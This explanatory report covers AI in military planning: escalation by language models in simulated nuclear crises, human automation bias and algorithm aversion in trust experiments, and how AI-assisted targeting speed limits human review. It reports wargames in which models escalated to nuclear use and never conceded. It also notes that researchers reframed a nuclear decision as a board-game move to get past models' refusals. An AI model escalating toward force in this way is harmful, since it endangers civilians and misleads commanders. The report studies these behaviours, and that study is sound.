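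Game rules can reward escalation even when the wording is neutral. In Payne's tournament, the more extreme action gained territory, and threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The scoring doesn't fully explain why no model ever conceded anything. A symbolic concession was numbered −5 and a return to the starting line 0, a tiny difference on a scale that runs to 1,000. But the rules didn't reward concessions either, whereas real governments sometimes trade them for something they want.

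A fixed list of options can hide such trades. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. In those 12, they usually proposed combining the listed options or attached conditions to one, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms control scenarios, all 14 responses that chose "None of the above" proposed conditional cooperation.

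Models may also escalate because nothing real is at stake. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models reason about nuclear war without it. The game format may add to this. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. People also act differently in games than in real life, and League and Dawson note that human wargamers have a strong bias toward action. A model that is reckless in a game may therefore be more careful with a request that looks real, but none of these experiments tested the same decision both ways.

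The evidence is strongest for wording and rules as causes, because changing them changed the behavior of the same model. Training probably explains much of the remaining difference between models. League and Dawson propose to separate some of these causes by running one version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the game assigns the goals and whether the players choose from a menu. This would cost little and would show whether earlier results came mostly from the studies' own rules, but it would not measure the effect of training or of real stakes.

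### From a head of state to a headquarters

If assigned goals do cause escalation, that is a problem for military planning. A president in a crisis can decide that a border dispute isn't worth a war, but a brigade starts planning when a higher headquarters gives it a mission. Because its goal is assigned, the brigade's situation resembles League and Dawson's third game more than their first two.

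But orders also remove options. A brigade has no nuclear weapons, can't widen the war on its own authority, and works within limits set by its superiors and the law. How often a simulated president uses nuclear weapons is therefore almost no help in predicting how often a planning tool would exceed a brigade's orders. At that level, a tool biased toward force might propose an attack where a delay would do, or a strike on a bridge that civilians need. The bias might also have nothing to do with force. In one of the staff college wargames, officers noticed a bias toward optimism about how well their own side would do, which an escalation score would not have measured.

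Simulated crises can show that models have biases, that these differ between models, and that small changes in a prompt can shift them. But they can't measure how strong the bias is in a particular planning tool, which has its own instructions, documents and safeguards. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. It favours detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, with doctrine and historical cases for the model to work from. This brings the test closer to real planning, but the choice of documents could introduce its own bias.

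A model may judge the results of a wargame as well as play in it. In the game Schneider's team designed, a language model updated the state of the world after each day's moves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's words then determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. If a headquarters used one model to draft a plan and to judge it in a wargame, the same optimism could make the plan bolder and its results look better.

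Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning without a safety case, a documented and auditable argument that a system is safe for a specific use. This is much stricter than Elbaum and Panter's position. The evidence supports Matlin at least on the need for testing, since a prompt that restrained one small model in one game may not restrain a different model in a headquarters. But Matlin's rule would also cover exercises like those at the staff college, where officers checked the agent's judgment every turn. Auditing those exercises as extensively as a nuclear planning system would be excessive.

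### What a commander would need to know

A soldier whose rifle always shoots left by about the same amount can correct for it by aiming right. To correct for a model's bias in the same way, a commander would need to know its direction and size on the kind of problem the headquarters faces. A general escalation score won't help much with planning a river crossing. It would be more useful to know, for example, that the model's plans accept a fifth more casualties than plans experienced officers drew up for the same missions. That comparison requires the officers' plans, and more runs of the model can't replace them because every run may have the same bias.

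The commander would also need to know how much the answers vary and what changes them. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured this by asking GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 100, its willingness to order an invasion, while varying seven facts about the situation. A high chance of victory raised the score by about 23 points and strong public support by about 26. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths counting least. The average score also differed between models, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but a staff could run the same kind of test on its own tool. If the estimated chance of success influenced that tool's answers as much, the commander would know to check the estimate before reading the recommendation.

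Any measurement of a model's behavior in a simulated crisis applies only to the version, prompt and language tested, and conditions in a real operation can still change the result. A commander who had seen GPT-5.2 only in those of Payne's games that had no deadline would have concluded that it was too cautious, and might have made its plans more forceful to compensate. But a headquarters almost always plans against a deadline, and under a deadline that correction would have made things worse.

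## When officers accept or reject an AI recommendation

A commander who has learned that a planning tool leans toward force still has to act on that knowledge when the next plan arrives. Some people err through automation bias, and others through *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. A commander who rejects sound plans along with faulty ones replaces the software's errors with the staff's own and uses up planning time. This can still look like healthy independence, because a commander who rejects everything is plainly in charge.

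### How people misjudge a machine

Automation bias can lead to errors of *commission*, from following wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, from missing what the machine failed to flag. Suppose a planning tool lists a bridge's capacity as 70 tons when it is only 40. A planner who trusts the tool and sends tanks across commits an error of commission. If the tool fails to flag that two battalions will reach the bridge at the same hour, and the staff misses the clash because it has stopped checking for them, the staff commits an error of omission.

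People may also follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe *moral buffering* in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*: a person who leaves a hard decision to a machine can share the blame if it turns out badly. If a convoy is lost, an officer who overruled the software has to explain that choice alone, while one who followed it can cite its recommendation. The commander answers for the loss either way, but staff officers who might have objected to the recommendation have a reason to keep quiet.

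More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who check a tool that is almost always right rarely find a mistake, so they eventually put their effort into other work.

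In a hypothetical example, one tool produces 10 faulty plans in every 100, and a wary staff catches eight of them, so two get through. A better tool produces only one faulty plan in every 100, but a staff that has learned to trust it catches only 20 percent of such plans, so an average of 0.8 get through. An army could reasonably prefer the better tool, even though its staff would catch a smaller share of the errors. But if each of the better tool's errors does more than two and a half times as much damage as one of the worse tool's, the army would be safer with the worse tool and a wary staff.

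*Anchoring* means staying close to the first proposal seen, even after reasons to abandon it appear. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on trusting the source. A staff can anchor on a colleague's sketch, last year's plan or its own first idea. Because each repair starts from what is already on the map, the staff may keep a draft that everyone knows is flawed. Warning officers that the software makes mistakes might therefore reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

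### Vincennes and Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors in the combat center reported a descending Iranian fighter. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias, because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the system's correct output in favor of their own wrong judgment.

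The crew would certainly have done better to rely on the system's data, but it is less clear that they distrusted the machine. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, which suggests that the sailors misread the data because they expected an attack. Anchoring on an early human report of a fighter seems to explain the error at least as well as aversion to an algorithm does.

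During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system.

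A crew that trusts a machine because its instructors said to is following procedure, and may have no personal bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and suggest that researchers could test the effect of such procedures on teams in a laboratory. Experiments on individuals can't measure that effect. A general instruction to trust machines less would be a poor lesson to draw from the two cases, because it would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the Vincennes.

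### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on military AI advice used a task that takes seconds. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used a short list of identifying features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones. In the later rounds, they had less time and could see less of the aircraft.

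In each real round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. In the rest, they got no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied the adviser's description, which said either that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training.

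Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred an AI to a human. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to using it properly.

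The switching rate doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, though. It counts people who correct a mistake after good advice along with people who abandon a right answer after bad advice, which is automation bias. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that people who know AI well are discerning, or just that they are stubborn. Results for participants who had done badly in practice support the first explanation for that group. About half of the switches by those who knew little about AI were for the better, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew the most.

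People's confidence in their own visual judgment also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The high scorers also considered how well tested the AI was, switching in about 20 percent of rounds for a well-tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in training.

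### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the two biases using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

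| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because their denominators appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, and it predicts rates about twice as high (see the table's last row). The cadets still did much better than the civilians, and they were probably even harder to mislead than these rates suggest. If their first answers were right more often, as they were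 in practice, wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem: they probably include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, as random assignment implies, the civilians received correct advice about 796 times. Rejecting it 718 times would be a rate of 90 percent, which is hard to believe. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, then in roughly 200 of their 229 "rejections" they agreed with the AI.

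The figures don't show that either group rejected good advice more often than it accepted bad advice, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers. A better measure would count only the rounds in which a participant was wrong and the AI was right.

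The AI's advice in this experiment was right half the time on questions with two possible answers, so it was no more useful than a coin toss. The participants didn't know this, but it was sensible to ignore the AI and study the picture. Ten rounds with such an unreliable aid also can't show whether people grow careless with an accurate one, which is the greater danger with good planning software.

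The three years between the surveys make it harder to explain the cadets' advantage. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task hasn't changed and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably grown only a little. That argument is weaker for this comparison group because young people with a university education are among the most likely to have started using chatbots since 2022. The researchers also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years.

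Other differences between the groups could also matter. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 59 percent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that the academy's teaching about AI protected its cadets, although general military training might have done so.

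The cadets responded sensibly to evidence about the adviser, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

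Neither version of the experiment tested errors of omission. Participants who got no advice couldn't revise their answers, so the researchers couldn't see whether people became less watchful when an adviser stayed silent. In a headquarters, an AI might stay silent by failing to warn about fuel or by filtering out a report.

### Decisions to shoot or strike

Soldiers also sometimes ignore AI altogether. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a rifle, handgun, camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

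Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees did need help in one set of clips, where they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, but accurate labels did not measurably improve their choices. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some trainees to disregard every label. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

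The largest test on military personnel comes from Israel. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler set out to test whether decision-makers would give more weight to target intelligence from AI, because it seems objective, or from human analysts, because someone is accountable for it. They published the results in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

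Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume, without testing the idea, that officers will rubber-stamp AI targets, but also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

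This is good evidence that Israeli soldiers hold machines to a higher standard than people when lives are visibly at stake. Whether it shows aversion in the strict sense depends on the quality of the targets. If the software's targets were as sound as the analysts', participants were either too hard on the software or too easy on their colleagues, and the difference in approval rates can't show which. With more detail, approval rates were equal, so participants no longer favored the human source, but they could still have been approving bad strikes from both.

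Senior American officers express similar caution when surveyed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war with a major power and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and effect on civilians.

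On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.68 when humans shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.47 for technology that caused the most civilian casualties. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so reducing the AI's role did not always increase trust.

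Lushenko's survey concerned strategic decision-making, but the features it varied fit a drone better than a planning tool. It also measured officers' stated trust without giving them any recommendations to accept or reject, and an officer who reports low trust in a survey may still follow a recommendation when tired. Nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities took a similar survey the next month. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed the most to the mission, so the caution of West Point's cadets may not extend to every future officer.

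### The team that kept a flawed plan

The evidence from planning itself is much thinner, and it points the other way. On July 18, 2025, officers on an Army War College course for theater army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system on a classified network. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. Wilcox and Metcalf recount that the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

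Donovan's first plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team realized this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change its approach and nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the speaker treated the AI's approval as a reason to discount a flaw the team had already found. The team's slowness looks more like anchoring, since its members knew what was wrong and had time to fix it but kept working from the first draft. Of the conditions needed for a correction, willingness to overrule the AI was the weakest, though the team was willing in the end.

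As Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, this evidence is anecdotal. They describe one team and quote one member. The article has no comparison with a team given a flawed draft by a human planner, and human staffs cling to bad plans too. A second exercise in the same article is evidence against anchoring. On July 1, student strategists planning a US response to a Chinese cyberattack ended with a proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation.

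That second exercise did contain something like an error of omission. Neither the students' proposals nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan until the lead facilitator pointed out the gap. The exercise materials hadn't mentioned Taiwan either, so the students might have overlooked it without any software. But in this case Donovan would not have helped a staff that expected it to list whatever they had forgotten.

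Anchoring could also spread beyond one team. Wide use of language models can make people's thinking more alike, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described by Defense One (2026). If three planners start from similar drafts, a commander who asks each of them for a second opinion may get much the same answer from all three.

### Why a plan differs from an aircraft

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed so much.

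| Study | Participants | Task | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Identify aircraft | Usually, in the easier rounds | Switching peaked among people who knew a little about AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Identify aircraft | Yes, in the rounds used to measure bias | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
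| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Yes, by watching the video | No detectable effect of AI labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Better when they had more detail | Less approval for AI than for human analysts |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior officers | Rate their trust | No advice to check | More trust with precision, shared control and regulation |
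| Wilcox and Metcalf | One team of staff officers | Plan a campaign | Only by working through the plan | Slow to abandon a flawed AI plan |

People seem to trust their own judgment over a machine's when they can see the answer, and to rely on the machine when finding the answer would take real work. Someone who doubts an aircraft identification can look at the wing again, but someone who doubts a campaign plan has no picture to check it against, and may learn that the plan was wrong only when the fuel runs out. The Donovan team needed about half an hour of play to find a flaw that someone could have found on paper by adding up the resources.

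Whether officers form their own view before or after seeing the machine's advice also matters, and may explain more than any factor specific to machines. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Anyone who anchored on that answer would have kept it and looked averse to the algorithm. The Donovan team saw the machine's plan first, so anchoring would have kept the team's plan close to it. Anchoring could therefore produce apparent aversion in the laboratory and over-reliance in a headquarters. The staff college officers who repeatedly overruled their AI agent fit this explanation, because they had drawn up their own plans before using it.

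A plan also contains many separate claims, and officers may treat them differently. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught wrong unit designations and travel times, which they could check against an order or a map, much as the cadets checked a wing. Whether the main attack should go north or south is harder to check. A staff could correct twenty small errors in a draft and feel that it had reviewed the plan thoroughly, yet leave the central choice unexamined.

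The Israeli result seems the most likely to transfer to planning. A commander who reads that a plan will probably kill forty civilians is in much the same position as an officer approving a strike, and will probably question the software at least as hard as they would a human planner. But this scrutiny depends on the plan stating the expected deaths. An optimistic assumption about enemy artillery comes with no such estimate and may not arouse the same suspicion. The cadets' 8.3 percent should not transfer at all, because it measures a ten-second decision about one object by people who had already made up their minds.

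### The missing experiment

None of these researchers gave many staffs the same planning problem and varied where the first draft came from. Such an experiment would need at least four groups. One would plan without a draft, and the other three would receive identical drafts. Of those three, one would be told that the draft came from AI, and another that it came from a human planner. The last would also be told that it came from AI, but would see it only after sketching its own plan. If the staffs with the AI label corrected fewer flaws than those with the human label, that would be automation bias. If both corrected equally few, and those who sketched first corrected more, the cause would be anchoring.

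Some drafts should be sound, or the researchers would mistake a staff that rejects everything for a vigilant one. The faulty drafts should both make a false claim, such as giving the wrong weight limit for a bridge, and leave out a danger, so that the experiment would finally measure errors of omission. Partway through, the staff could receive a report that makes the flaw obvious. The researchers would record when each staff noticed the flaw, whether it changed the plan and how far the final version moved from the draft. Judges who didn't know the draft's source would score the result.

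The main obstacle to such an experiment is the number of officers it would need. Suppose staffs correct 80 percent of serious flaws in a human's draft and 60 percent in an AI's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 staffs in each of four groups, or more than 300 in all. With five officers per staff, that comes to about 1,600 people. The Israeli experiments had more participants, but needed each of them for minutes rather than hours. Having each staff plan several missions would reduce the number, but a staff that had found one planted flaw would search the next draft harder than it would in war.

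## How planning speed limits the time for review

An officer who has found a flaw in a plan and is willing to reject it still needs time to act. Planning software can save hours of staff work, and a commander could use that time to check the plan. But the software can also lead everyone to expect a decision sooner. How the saved time is used depends largely on whether the enemy or the headquarters sets the deadline.

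### Why armies want tempo

The usual explanation of tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. He described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes events, orients itself by working out what they mean, decides what to do, and acts. Officers call this the OODA loop. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change, so the opponent keeps acting on outdated information.

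Suppose a brigade completes a planning cycle every six hours and its enemy every twelve. By the time the enemy acts at midnight on what it saw at noon, the brigade has moved twice. The brigade could add two hours of review to each cycle and still be faster. But if the enemy's cycle takes ten minutes, the enemy can act 12 times during the same two-hour review. In general, a pause of length *p* gives an opponent with a cycle of length *T* about *p*/*T* extra moves. The same pause therefore puts the commander at a greater disadvantage when the opponent speeds up, even if the commander's own staff works as before.

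Speed was only part of Boyd's theory. Orientation shapes what a side looks for and which options it considers, so a headquarters that has misread the situation will make wrong moves more often if it speeds up. Much of a commander's review is checking whether the staff has read the situation correctly, which is part of orientation, so a headquarters that cuts review to save time drops part of the cycle it wants to speed up.

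### When review becomes the slowest step

In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, software drafted options in about 8 seconds, while people took about 16 minutes. If an officer spends four minutes checking the options in either case, review takes up a fifth of the manual process and about 97 percent of the automated one. The software makes the whole process almost five times faster. Even instant drafting would make it only five times faster, so any further speedup would have to come from shortening the officer's review.

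The number of options adds to the pressure. At two minutes' review each, the 6,000 solutions that one company's tool produced in an hour for about 20 problems would take:

6,000 × 2 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 person-hours

If a planning tool produces 6,000 solutions in an hour and one officer can review 30 in that time, five officers could review 150, or 2.5 percent. Reviewing all of them would take 200 officers doing nothing else.

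If those five pick solutions at random and 30 percent of all the solutions are faulty, their estimate of the fault rate will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true figure. This helps them judge the software but not the plan they are about to send. If they instead read the top seven or eight solutions to each problem, they would check the plans they are most likely to use but would be trusting the software's ranking of the other 290 or so.

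The 200 hours overstate the burden in one way, because a staff needs only one solution to each problem. One officer could check 20 chosen solutions in 40 minutes. That officer might find a fault in a chosen plan, but not a better plan far down the list. The number of decisions a force carries out in an hour therefore limits review most, and some developers want that number to be very high. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the ultimate goal for Maven as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour," which would leave a commander working alone 3.6 seconds for each.

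### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence that AI speeds up military staffs is about how many people they need. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the 18th Airborne Corps' 20 Maven users with the more than 2,000 people in a 2003 targeting cell. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the corps' first experiment with Maven to August 2020, when the test "did not go especially well", and the 20-person result to 2022.

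Kahn and colleagues describe the same result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the CSET paper describes it as a hundredfold cut in staff. If 20 people do the same work in the same time as before, the commander has as long to decide but far fewer colleagues who might object. If the work takes a hundredth of the time, the commander also has to decide faster.

At the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a staff of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, while the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell would have had two hours. That cell presumably spent much of its time collecting and copying data, so the two-hour figure doesn't show how carefully it checked each target. The comparison also covers only staff size and output, so it can't show whether the smaller team catches as many errors.

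### Saving time and shortening the cycle

The US military plans each day of air operations over a 72-hour cycle. In the timetable that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, planners finish the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins, finish allocating aircraft and weapons 18 hours before, and issue the order 12 hours before. Planners take about 12 to 18 hours to work out by hand which aircraft fly which missions and in what sequence. Software like the kind delivery companies use could produce a schedule in minutes, and people might need a few hours to review and adjust it.

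Suppose the software cuts this step from 15 hours to three. The headquarters could keep the 72-hour cycle and spend the 12 saved hours checking targets and testing alternatives. Or it could try to shorten the cycle to 60 hours, though the saving might be smaller if stages overlap. Only the first option gives the commander more time for judgment.

A shorter cycle can still make a plan more accurate. Under the present timetable, the target list is already 36 hours old when the flying day begins, and a late change can force planners to reassign aircraft throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that people can work through such changes in time only in the simplest cases. If software could rework the schedule in minutes, a commander could remove a doubtful target the night before without disrupting the other missions. A commander who rejects a brigade's plan in the 23rd hour also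 has better choices if the staff can draft another in half an hour. Faster planning therefore makes it easier to reject a target or a plan, as long as someone has had time to find a reason to reject it.

*Beyond Targeting* uses ammunition resupply as an example of how a staff could use the time that software saves. The staff could respond sooner, or spend longer reviewing plans and exploring alternatives, and the paper treats both uses as legitimate. But it warns that leaders who see how fast the software moves information may underestimate the people and time that judgment requires. Officers may check less themselves if they assume the software has already cross-checked everything.

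Speeding up one step puts pressure on the next. Maven helped artillery units find and engage targets faster, so they would run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply sped up too. Human approval can become the next bottleneck in the same way. Planners can speed up resupply with better schedules and more trucks, but speeding up approval may take away time the reviewer needs to think.

The captains at Fort Polk are the clearest example of officers using the time they saved to understand the fight instead of issuing orders sooner. They still took about 23 hours to produce each order. But their brigade had a fixed planning window, and a brigade whose commander wanted the order sooner might have used the same tools differently.

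### The pace of strikes on Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest test so far of how AI-assisted staffs use their speed. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by March 5, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* cites a sworn Pentagon statement that described 2,000 munitions used on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon made that statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress how much Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed.

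DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as giving a figure of "13,000 targets in 38 days" for the whole air campaign. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports 13,000 airstrikes, although one target can take several strikes.

By these figures, the pace of strikes fell by about two-thirds after the first day. If US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 2,000 within 96, they averaged about 333 a day over the next three days. The average over all 38 days was 342. Planners had had weeks to prepare for the busiest day, so a high number of strikes does not by itself mean that reviews were short.

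An Army unit told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and might reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools. This account comes from Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*, which relays reporting by 404 Media. The table shows how many officers each pace would require if each target got ten minutes of review and each officer worked one 12-hour shift a day.

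| Pace | Targets a day | One target every | Review time a day | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army deployment with AI | 55 | 26 minutes | 9 hours | 1 |
| Iran, 38-day average | 342 | 4 minutes | 57 hours | 5 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 167 hours | 14 |
| Army projection | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 833 hours | 70 |
| Maven goal, if kept up all day | 24,000 | 3.6 seconds | 4,000 hours | 334 |

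Ten minutes is an assumption, and a real target would need several reviewers, including a lawyer. But even an hour of review per target would have required only about 29 officers at the average pace in Iran, and 84 on the first day. A large command could supply that many, so the pace of the campaign didn't rule out careful review, though Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Time alone would not always have been enough, since ten more minutes with the same outdated record might not have saved the school in Minab.

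Lacey makes the stronger claim that Maven made targeting five times faster and Claude then made it another ten times faster, but doesn't specify which steps these figures cover. If the combined fiftyfold gain applies to the whole process, people must also be spending less time on it, unless their part took up no more than 2 percent of the original time. If the gain covers only searching and sorting, the time for review may not have changed.

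All of these figures concern targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the attention given to AI targeting obscures how the technology is changing planning and coordination. The public record of the Iran war likewise contains many counts of strikes but no figures for how long commanders spent on plans that AI had helped draft.

### Approving a target and checking it

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough. They were apparently speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* describes the hearing, whose witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

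According to Oliverio, critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. An officer can approve a target in a second, but authenticating it means finding out, for example, whether a building marked as a barracks is still one. If the officer has time only to approve, their authority over the strike is largely formal.

Defenders of current practice point to the number of people involved. Global Security Review argues that targeting remains a command process, whatever the machines contribute, because analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders make the final decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it.

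This is a good answer to the claim that machines now choose whom to kill, but it doesn't address the witnesses' concern. The procedure includes a lawyer's review whether the lawyer has 20 seconds per target or an hour. The layers of review provide real protection only if each reviewer has enough time and can see something the previous one missed.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from an April 2024 *+972 Magazine* article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, the Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that reviewers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports, but no public record of review times settles the matter.

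Lacey repeats the figure but explains it differently, writing that Lavender found targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide. In Abraham's account, people had chosen to review targets that quickly. Kahn and colleagues also hold human policy responsible, tracing the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. Commanders who accept a lower level have decided that less checking is enough. A chance to strike a moving person may pass in 20 seconds, but commanders can usually take longer to review a name on a list. If the reports are true, they are better evidence that people chose to hurry than that Lavender left them no time.

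### Lacey's case for orders set in advance

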